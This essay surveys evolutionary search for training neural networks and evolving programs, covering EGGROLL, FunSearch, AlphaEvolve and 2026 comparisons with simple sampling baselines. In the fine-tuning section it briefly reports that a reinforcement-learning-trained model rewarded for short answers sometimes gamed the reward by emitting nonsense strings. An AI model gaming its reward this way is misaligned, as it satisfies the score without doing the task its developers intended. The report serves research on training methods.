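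Trying candidates that are not parity functions does not help either. The squares of any candidate's correlations with all 2ⁿ parity functions add up to at most 1. If the smallest correlation the process can detect is 0.01, each candidate correlates detectably with at most 10,000 of them. With 100 inputs there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible targets, so a search would need on the order of 10²⁶ trials.

Yet parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each labelled example gives one equation about the secret subset, and a little over a hundred of them are normally enough to solve for it by elementary algebra. The organism's experiences contained this information, but averaging them into a single score discarded it. Turing made much the same complaint about rewards and punishments, which the parity example makes precise.

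The proof assumes that no intermediate step is rewarded. EQU, which the Avida populations evolved, is a parity function of two bits with the output reversed. A parity of 100 bits can be built from 99 such two-bit steps, and selection could build it one step at a time if each were rewarded. But for an environment to reward the right steps, its rewards would already have to depend on which bits are in the secret subset.

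### Evolution strategies and gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, uses backpropagation to compute the slope of the error for every weight at once. This takes only a few times as much computation as finding the error itself. For a network with a billion weights, one pass gives a billion slopes, whereas testing the network for selection gives a single number. A gradient therefore provides far more information per trial when its slopes show how to reduce the error. Gradient descent has no special advantage on parity, because a gradient averaged over many examples also consists of correlations with the target, and for parity almost all of them are close to zero.

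Evolution strategies can estimate that gradient from scores alone. The version now used on large networks keeps one central set of weights *θ*. In each generation it makes *N* variants by adding random noise *σεᵢ* to every weight, where each *εᵢ* is a list of independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and *σ* sets the size of the noise. It scores each variant and then moves the centre:

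*θ* ← *θ* + *α* · (1/*N*) · Σ *Rᵢ εᵢ*

*Rᵢ* is the score of variant *i*, usually after subtracting the population's average, and *α* is the step size. The update moves the centre towards noise that led to a high score and away from noise that led to a low one. If the score is roughly linear over such small distances, each trial in effect measures the slope in one random direction, and the expected value of the sum points along the gradient.

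The trouble is that a network with *d* weights has *d* independent directions, and a random one is almost at right angles to the gradient when *d* is large. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the resulting error for a version that tests each direction with both signs. If the true gradient is *g* and the estimate is *ĝ*, the expected squared error is

E‖*ĝ* − *g*‖² = ((*d* + 1)/*N*) · ‖*g*‖²

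The number of directions must therefore grow in proportion to the number of weights to keep the same accuracy. With 8 billion weights and 30 directions, the typical error is about 16,000 times as long as the gradient. Kaya and Hashemi also checked the estimator on a real language model, one block of 256 weights at a time, using 8,192 directions. The correlation between the estimate and the gradient from backpropagation was about 0.98, as the formula predicts.

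The right amount of noise also depends on the size of the network. Random noise on *d* weights moves the network a distance of about *σ*√*d*, so a value of *σ* that barely affects a small network can ruin the performance of a large one. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that *σ* must shrink faster than 1/√*d* for the expected update to approach the true gradient, and that if it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit even for some smooth score functions. In tests by Kaya and Hashemi on two small language models, increasing *σ* from 0.001 to 0.004 reduced the average reward by 70% to 100%.

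Sarkar and colleagues also made very large populations practical. Most of a network's weights are in large matrices, and giving each variant its own random version of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 16.8 million random numbers. Their method, EGGROLL, multiplies a random column by a random row, which takes only 8,192. The variants can then share most of their arithmetic and run at up to 91% of the model's ordinary speed. The sum of these products over a large population can still change the matrix in every direction. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the squared error for a matrix of this size.

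Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch on text. Its weights were 8-bit integers, which are awkward to train with ordinary gradient methods. With the largest population, 1,048,576 members, the resulting model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of unseen text. A model of a more standard design, trained by a basic form of gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, needed 3.58 bits. However, the EGGROLL run took about 180 times as many processor hours. A population of two did much worse on the same data. These results roughly match the theory, which predicts that selection can train a network from scratch but needs a very large number of trials.

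### Fine-tuning with a population of thirty

The same theory seems to rule out small populations for large models, so the results in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) were surprising. Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies with a population of 30 to improve already-trained language models of up to 8 billion weights. They say earlier work used 10,000 variants or more for models with millions of weights or fewer, although Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population in the best-known of those studies at 1,440.

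The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues used reinforcement learning as the comparison. It is the usual method for this kind of training, and it samples answers from the model and makes the rewarded ones more likely. They tried two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, the second with two settings. Every method evaluated the same number of training samples.

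| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
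| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used one fixed set for evolution strategies, so the tuning did not favour evolution strategies. In a second test, they rewarded a model for short answers. With reinforcement learning, the model sometimes earned the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. It did not do this in any of the reported runs with evolution strategies, even without a penalty.

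Later tests support the claim that the method works, but its advantage varies. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL on a 1.5-billion-weight model and reached 35% on Countdown, against 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. They chose RWKV, a type of model that needs little memory for each answer in progress, so EGGROLL could run 1,024 answers in parallel, while GRPO could run 64. On Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 13% to 30% on one set of competition mathematics problems and from 7% to 33% on another, but only from 11% to 13% on a third.

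Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning does not have the exact gradient either. When a reward arrives only at the end of an answer, the method has to estimate from samples which words contributed to it. It also adds randomness at every word, so the noise builds up over a long answer. Qiu and colleagues instead add noise once, to the weights, and then let each variant give its most likely answer. They also suggest that adding noise to the weights smooths out a jagged reward, because the method follows the average score of many models with similar weights. This might also explain the lack of nonsense answers, since a model that exploits a flaw in the reward may be surrounded by similar models that score badly. They say this explanation still needs direct evidence.

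Qiu and colleagues suggest that 30 variants may be enough to train billions of weights because language models have a low "intrinsic dimension", meaning that adjusting a model to a new task requires changes in relatively few independent directions. The mathematics of the estimator makes this plausible. Its errors average out to zero, so a small step improves the score by the same expected amount however many weights there are. Curvature in the score makes these errors harmful, and the harm is roughly proportional to the total curvature over all directions, divided by *N*. If the score curves sharply in a few hundred directions and is nearly flat in the other billions, most of the error moves the model in ways that hardly affect the score.

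Kaya and Hashemi's experiments fit this account, although they were designed for another purpose. EGGROLL normally tests each random direction twice, once with each sign. Kaya and Hashemi tested each direction once and compared its score with the average score of the other variants, so the same number of trials covered twice as many directions. This halved the squared error of the estimate. But with equal numbers of updates and trials, 13 of 14 comparisons showed no clear difference in performance, which suggests that this error was not what limited fine-tuning.

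They gained far more by using the savings to make more updates. With the same training time, 11 of the 14 comparisons showed a significant improvement. For example, a 14-billion-weight model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 44.7% to 52.8%, with an average of 523 updates instead of 200. The number of updates apparently mattered more than the accuracy of each one, which suggests that not every weight has to be set correctly.

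The search also uses little information. Qiu and colleagues ran the short-answer test for 1,000 generations of 30 variants, so each run used 30,000 scores. Because a computer can regenerate all the random noise from short seed numbers, the scores contain everything the training data contributed to the change in the model. At a generous ten bits each, they would fit in less than 40 kilobytes. That is tiny compared with 7 billion weights, and it can be enough only because the model had already learned to read and answer questions through gradient descent, which uses a far richer signal.

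Evolution strategies have a clearer role where no useful gradient exists. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to networks whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. A small change to a weight usually changes nothing in these networks, but occasionally it adds or removes a pulse. Averaging over random noise in the weights smooths out these jumps, and the estimator can track how the average changes without needing a formula for it.

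## Language models as the source of variation

Random changes work much better on the weights of a neural network than on the text of a program. A small enough change to a weight alters the network's behaviour only slightly, but almost any change to program text is a large one. In the line "average = total / count", changing a random letter usually produces an undefined name, so the program stops with an error. If the division sign becomes a minus sign, the program runs but gives wrong answers. Useful changes also tend to require several edits together. To rename "count", a programmer has to change it everywhere, and every version in between is broken.

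Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary search that evolves programs, has mostly avoided ordinary programming languages for this reason. Researchers instead choose a small set of instructions for each problem, as Real and colleagues did with their 65 operations, so that random changes have a fair chance of doing something useful. Choosing the set takes expertise, and the choice limits which programs can evolve.

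Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random mutation with a language model in *Evolution through Large Models*. Their "diff model" learned from changes programmers made to files on the code-sharing site GitHub and from the short message describing each change. Given a file and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model predicts a plausible matching edit.

"Evolution through Large Models" compared random mutation with mutation by a diff model on a short program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The experiment introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one at a time and then changing the two to a three. For each buggy version, it measured how often a single mutation fixed every bug. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 random mutations fixed all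 five. The diff model, with only 300 million weights, could fix all five at once. Its success rate dropped mainly when the fifth bug was added, which was a wrong number instead of a wrong variable name.

The program computes a parity function, which is hard to find from scores alone. But the diff model was given the text of the damaged program, which probably still resembled enough of the code in its training data for the model to predict the correct version.

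Lehman and colleagues then used the model as the variation operator in a search for programs that describe two-dimensional walking robots. Starting from one mediocre handwritten program, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working ones in a domain absent from the model's training data. They kept the robots in a MAP-Elites archive, a grid in which each cell holds the best candidate found so far with a particular combination of features. An unusual design can stay in the archive as a starting point for later designs even if a more common one scores better.

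The following year, a system called FunSearch used the same idea to make a mathematical discovery. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible with no three in a line, where each coordinate of a point is 0, 1 or 2. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points to choose from. The researchers wrote a fixed program that adds points one at a time in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The search evolved only the function that sets the priorities.

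Each prompt gave a frozen model two earlier versions of this function, the lower-scoring one first, and then the opening line of a third version to complete. The evaluator discarded programs that failed and scored the rest. The search divided the population into "islands" that evolved separately. It periodically wiped out the worse half of the islands and restarted each of those from a good program on a surviving island. After about a million samples, FunSearch had produced a program that generates 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before.

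People contributed at the end of the search as well as at the beginning. In a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, which helped them construct much larger solutions of that type. They report that the results were not very sensitive to the choice of language model, as long as it had been trained on enough code.

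### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that begins when a person supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The program can be crude but must run, and markers in it show which parts may change. For a geometry problem, the evaluator may only need to check that a construction obeys the rules and measure its size.

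AlphaEvolve then assembles a prompt. It draws a parent and several other programs from its archive, called the program database, and adds their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers. The prompt can also include advice that the language model wrote in an earlier step. This advice evolves in a separate archive.

The language model outputs a set of edits, each pairing a piece of the existing code with its replacement. In one published example, the parent is a small program for classifying images. The output begins with the rationale that a larger network with more regularisation (a restraint on overfitting) should generalise better, and the edits then increase the number of layer blocks from three to six and change the training method. Novikov and colleagues used two models from Google's Gemini 2.0 family, a fast one to produce many candidates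 and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions.

Next, the evaluator runs the edited program, usually on small or easy cases first to eliminate faulty candidates with little computation. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch needed millions, so it can use around 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate. Finally, the program and its scores go into the database, which combines islands with a grid similar to MAP-Elites and is used to build later prompts.

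The candidates that evolve are often methods of searching for the answer. In many of the mathematical problems, each candidate was a search program that had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. Programs that made large gains from a random start tended to win early in a run, and programs good at fine-tuning won later.

### What AlphaEvolve has found

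The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969, applied twice, takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer than 49 that worked for ordinary real or complex numbers and could also be reused on the blocks of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve started from a standard gradient-based program for finding such methods and evolved better programs, which found methods that beat the best known count for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. One of these programs evolved through 15 mutations, which added, among other changes, random noise to help the search explore and a penalty for values far from a whole or half number.

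Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny. For a problem posed by Paul Erdős, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In eleven dimensions, it raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one from 592 to 593.

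Google has put several other results to practical use. One is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. If a job would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory, that machine's priority is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest priority. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and they reach that minimum when *c* and *m* are equal. The rule therefore favours machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate, which makes it less likely that memory will sit idle on a machine with no processor capacity left. After testing the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, Google adopted it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

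AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI processor. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, but software used at a later design stage had independently found the same saving. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23% and shortened the whole training by 1%. Because Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits, the system slightly sped up the training of the models it relies on, though faster training alone does not make the next model better at proposing edits.

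To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered, Novikov and colleagues changed them one at a time. A "no evolution" version gave the model the same starting program every time. The other four versions left out the background information, used only a small language model, stopped the advice in the prompts from evolving, or let only one function in the file change. Every version did worse than the full system. They tested all five changes on matrix multiplication but only the first two on the sphere problem, so the evidence that a stronger model helps comes from a single task.

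AlphaEvolve's later results cover a wider range of fields. In theoretical computer science, certain highly connected networks help to prove how hard a problem is. Earlier computer searches had found such networks with only up to 10 nodes, and Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes examples that AlphaEvolve found with as many as 163. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a 30% reduction in one type of DNA sequencing error and quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. AlphaEvolve also increased how often a neural network finds a workable solution to a problem in running power grids, from 14% of cases to over 88%.

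Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and general release followed on 9 July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote the payments company Klarna, which doubled the speed of a training pipeline after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs. Such figures come from the seller and its satisfied customers, so they show that the method can be useful but not how often it fails. Customers must still supply the starting program and the evaluator.

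### What the proposer's knowledge adds

A language model can draw on anything it learned in training when it makes an edit, so it can be hard to tell whether it discovered an idea or recalled it. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius also quote a university laboratory that used AlphaEvolve to model how death rates change with age. The laboratory says the system rediscovered a formula from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The formula may not have been in the prompt, but it was very probably in the language model's training data.

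*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepEvolve, a system in which language models search the scientific literature before each edit. One model writes search queries, another searches the web and summarises what it finds, and a third turns the findings into a proposal with an outline of the code. A coding model implements the proposal, and a debugging model tries to repair the code if it crashes. The evaluator and archive work much as in AlphaEvolve.

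Liu and colleagues ran the search with and without the literature research on two of their nine tasks. They did not have AlphaEvolve's code, so they followed OpenEvolve, an open-source reproduction.

| Task | Starting score | Best without research | Best with research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.791 | 0.797 (generation 1) | 0.815 (generation 5) |
| Packing circles into a square | 0.389 | 2.735 (generation 10) | 2.981 (generation 4) |

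On the molecule task, the search without research produced its best program in the first generation and then stopped improving. This suggests that the model stopped producing useful ideas while the search still had trials left. On circle packing, the search made most of its improvement without research. The starting program was weak because its designers had written it for exactly 26 circles, and it often failed with other numbers.

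Edits by a language model do not run reliably on every task. DeepEvolve's proposals often changed several files, and without the debugging model, between 13% and 96% of them ran successfully, depending on the task. On the hardest task, debugging raised the share from 13% to 99%.

Knowledge can also come from experiments on the candidate itself. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of each island and let it run up to ten experiments before each formal evaluation. The agent remembers its earlier attempts and can read any program in the archive. They compared this with an otherwise identical system in which the agents could not experiment.

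One task was online bin packing. Items of size 20 to 100 arrive one at a time, and each must be placed immediately in a bin with a capacity of 150, using as few bins as possible. The agents had no access to the sequences used for scoring, but could generate their own by the same method. The table gives the average percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a theoretical minimum, over five runs with each model. The starting rule, which puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it, scored 6.55%.

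| Language model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% | 5.54% | 5.74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% | 6.30% | 5.54% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% | 5.98% | 6.13% |

The agents that experimented also did better on new sequences and on a second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop. Their runs cost about 2.6 to 13 times as much as runs without experiments. At equal cost, they still did better on bin packing, but on scheduling the agents that didn't experiment were ahead at first.

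One agent's first submission shows how the experiments helped. The agent generated 400 sequences and measured where the starting rule wasted space. It found that 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item to fit. It then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, given the room it had left, and wrote a rule that puts each item where it reduces the expected waste most. This submission cut the excess on the hidden sequences from 6.55% to 5.39%. Turing hoped an experimenter would work this way, tracing a weakness to its cause and designing a change to fix it.

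But the agent also adjusted 13 numbers in its rule by trial and error on its 400 sequences, and the count of formal evaluations doesn't include those trials. Some of the benefit of experimenting therefore comes from extra search.

Peng and colleagues also had the system identify twelve hidden equations from data. With experiments, it recovered the form of eleven, using 316 formal evaluations in total. Without experiments, it recovered six, used 3,988 evaluations and cost nearly twice as much. They ran each method only once per equation, so the counts could easily change if the tests were repeated.

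One equation described a population whose growth rate rises and falls in a regular cycle. The other constants are easy to fit once the frequency is known, but the standard fitting routine settled on a wrong frequency. The agents that could experiment tested a range of frequencies against the data, and two of the three had the exact equation in their first submission. An agent that could not experiment began submitting guesses at its 54th submission, used the scores to narrow them down, and had the right frequency by its 107th.

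### Where the understanding sits

Evolutionary search is often described as selection without understanding, and this is still true of the selection step in AlphaEvolve. The language model may generate an explanation of why an edit should work, but the evaluator scores only the resulting program. Whether an edit survives therefore depends on how well the program performs, even if the explanation is wrong.

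A language model's edits depend on the program's purpose, the methods people have used on similar problems and the scores of earlier attempts, whereas random mutation has the same distribution whatever the program is for. There is good evidence that this difference matters. A language model trained on code diffs fixed sets of bugs that random mutation could not, and literature research and experiments both led to better programs under the same kind of selection.

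An evolutionary search that uses a language model to vary code benefits from the understanding of the programmers whose code the model was trained on, even if the model itself understands nothing. Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024), in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, attribute the model's usefulness as a variation operator to "pre-trained pattern matching and sequence completion capability", and those patterns come from code that people wrote with a purpose in mind.

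People also supply understanding directly. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. The Avida researchers made the same kind of contribution when they chose which simpler functions to reward.

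Selection still lets a search accumulate improvements that the model cannot reliably predict. If one proposed edit in twenty improves a program and a result needs fifteen improvements in a row, a model that wrote all fifteen edits without testing them would succeed about once in 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts. If the evaluator tests each edit and the search keeps the good ones, the same result takes about 300 trials. This advantage shrinks as the model gets better at predicting which edits will work. If nine edits in ten were improvements, the untested sequence would succeed about one time in five, and selection would save very little.

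The model's predictions are likely to be poor on open problems, because nobody knows the answer. The 512-point cap set could not have been in FunSearch's training data as a known result. The "no evolution" test also supports this, since AlphaEvolve did worse when the model could not build on earlier successes. Neither result shows that a search needs a large population.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. For each of 36 edits that had set a new best score in their run, they gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but were essentially never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible from the prompt. This may be too generous,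 because the prompt already contained a good parent program. If the parent scored above 76% of the new record, a typical repeat was worse than the parent. The record would then owe a good deal to a lucky sample that the search kept because of its score.

The same runs suggest that the models' understanding was uneven. About 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. Restoring a line can be sensible, but this share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. The models most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise its score.

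Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard statistical method with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program equalled or beat the best program from the full run. This suggests that a much simpler optimiser could have done most of the language model's work late in these runs.

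## Whether keeping a population is worth its cost

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve store large numbers of programs, although usually only the best one matters in the end. The simplest alternative is hill climbing, which keeps only the best candidate, makes variants of it, and moves to a variant that scores at least as well. Hill climbing fails when the score is deceptive, meaning that changes that raise it lead away from the best solutions. The search then reaches a candidate that no available change improves, and it has already discarded the others it might have built on. A hill climber would have discarded three of the Avida lineages that evolved EQU.

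Keeping a population protects against such dead ends but has drawbacks. In 2026 several groups tested whether searches that use language models still need a population, and most found that much simpler methods did about as well or better.

### Novelty, niches and islands

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, removes the goal from the score. Their best-known experiment evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and the correct route first led away from it. Scoring robots by how close they finished to the goal, which is the obvious choice, filled the population with robots that drove into a dead end and stayed there.

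Novelty search instead scored each robot by the average distance from its finishing point to the nearest finishing points of other robots, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier robots. Once several robots had finished in the same dead end, finishing there scored almost nothing, so selection favoured robots that ended up somewhere new. In the hard maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for selection based on closeness to the goal.

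Novelty search works well in the maze because the maze is closed, so a robot can finish in only a limited number of places, one of which is the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could continue to score as novel by driving off across empty ground, and novelty search lost nearly all of its advantage. It also helped that the finishing point was a sensible measure of difference, whereas computer programs can differ in endless useless ways.

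MAP-Elites, the grid archive that Lehman and colleagues used for their walking robots, keeps the score but limits which candidates compete with each other. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced it in 2015. The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into a grid of niches. The search picks an occupied niche, makes a variant of the candidate in it, and measures the variant's score and features. The variant enters the niche that matches its features if that niche is empty or the occupant has a lower score, so a tall, heavy robot never has to beat a short, light one.

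A grid grows quickly with the number of features. Two features with 20 levels each give 400 niches, and five give 3.2 million. A later variant scatters a fixed number of points through the feature space and assigns each candidate to the nearest point. CodeEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve, uses this variant. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) recommends the program's score and running time as the two features.

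Islands, the separate sub-populations that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also use, slow the spread of an early leader. If a leader's descendants double their share of a single population each generation, they go from 1% to all of it in about seven generations. On separate islands, other lines have time to develop. The islands exchange members now and then so good ideas can spread. In CodeEvolve the islands form a ring, and each sends copies of some of its better programs, but never the best one, to its two neighbours.

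ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, combines islands with an archive and is designed to get good results from relatively few trials. Its prompts show the language model a parent program and, as inspiration, other programs from the archive. Several of the tests of simpler methods compared them with ShinkaEvolve as the example of an elaborate evolutionary system.

### Nine problems at twenty dollars each

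*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two methods that fit in a single file of code. Independent sampling asks a language model to solve the problem from scratch, up to 2,000 times, and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for programs in rounds of 20. In each round after the first, it shows the model three programs from the previous round with their results, picked at random from those that ran without errors. After ten rounds it starts over.

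Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The goal of each problem is to find a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of circles, that improves a known bound. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The last column shows AlphaEvolve's results for reference, although its budget was probably much larger.

| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
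|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
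| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Of the nine problems, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five, and every method tied on two. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and another run might have changed some of these results. They seem to have given ShinkaEvolve a fair chance. One of its developers helped with the runs, Risi works at Sakana AI, and the researchers adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive.

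Sequential sampling keeps a small population from one round to the next, but it never uses the scores to choose which programs to build on. Its results suggest that showing a language model some working programs helps, and that choosing them carefully adds little at this budget.

Other parts of the set-up made a larger difference. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three when the prompt gave little more than the problem. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because the hints addressed mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. A comparison between two systems that use different prompts may therefore mostly measure the effect of the prompts.

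The clearest example is the uncertainty inequality, which concerns how tightly a function and its Fourier transform (the same function expressed as a mixture of waves) can both be confined. Candidates are weighted sums of standard functions. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the table searched over sums of four such functions, and improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight functions and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482. This reformulation, which people devised, improved the bound about twenty times as much as the search had.

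They conclude that different methods probably reach the same ceiling on a given problem, so doing better requires raising the ceiling. Most of the table fits this view, but the touching-spheres problem does not, because all three methods fell more than 150 spheres short of AlphaEvolve's 593 and so were far from a ceiling.

### The token price of a tested program

Searches with the same dollar budget can test very different numbers of programs. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, measured this by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Every search had 600,000 tokens per problem, worth about four dollars. They counted every call against that budget, including calls that only wrote notes or checked whether a program was new. Dividing the tokens used by the number of programs tested gives the average number of tokens per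 tested program.

The 40 test problems came from programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. Entrants in these contests write programs to find good solutions to tasks too hard to solve exactly, such as planning a patrol route for a camera car. Each search could test its programs on five public cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. Every search used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

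| Search | Programs tested per problem | Tokens per program (approx.) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 6,000 | 1426 |
| Port of ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 22,000 | 1402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 17,000 | 1458 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 11,000 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 15,000 | 1542 |

Independent refinement writes a program, revises it using its test results, and starts again from the problem statement after six turns. Xu and colleagues' FlashEvolve usually starts each new attempt from the best program so far. It beat their port of ShinkaEvolve (a version adapted to run in their test) by 140 points, and independent refinement beat the port by 158. With three runs per search, the experiment could detect differences of about 61 points, so both methods clearly beat the port, but the 18-point gap between them is too small to show which is better.

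The archive adds computation because the model has to read part of it every time it writes a program. In the port, the programs shown as inspiration filled 46% of a typical prompt. A fifth of its calls for new programs produced nothing that could run as a test. Storing old programs takes almost no resources, so a search could keep a large archive with little extra computation if it showed the model only one parent at a time.

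The number of tokens used per program explains only part of the difference. Independent sampling used the fewest tokens per program and did hardly better than the port. With twice as many tokens, the port tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve had tested with the original budget, but still scored 108 points lower. The port also improved less with each program it tested.

The refinement methods gave the model a list of the cases that had failed, with error messages, running times and scores. These details helped it diagnose failures. When Xu and colleagues reduced them to the number of valid cases and a total score, independent refinement fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs in the next turn, down from 52%. The final scores also fell, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance.

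The lead over the port also held on 36 other optimisation problems and on ten contests that took place after the model's training cutoff, but the lead over independent sampling was clear only on the original 40 problems.

### The evidence for archives

Assumpção and colleagues tested CodeEvolve by removing parts of it, and their results point the other way. The full system used islands, the MAP-Elites archive, and prompts that showed the model a parent's recent ancestors and two or three other programs. The researchers compared it with a plainer evolutionary search and with a "no evolution" version like the one in AlphaEvolve's tests. The full system found the best single solution on every problem and had the best average on most of them.

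The most detailed tests used the problem of packing 32 circles into a square so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. The search did not beat it when a simple list of the highest-scoring programs replaced the MAP-Elites archive, when programs could not move between islands, or when every island exchanged programs with every other. In the last case, the exchange probably made the islands too similar.

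These results are weaker than they sound. The full system's best packing was less than 0.06% better than AlphaEvolve's, so a very small difference determined whether a version beat AlphaEvolve. Assumpção and colleagues ran each version three times, and even the full system beat AlphaEvolve in only two runs. A version that beat AlphaEvolve a third of the time would still fail in all three runs about 30% of the time. The team also tested the archive and the exchange between islands on only this one problem, with one language model.

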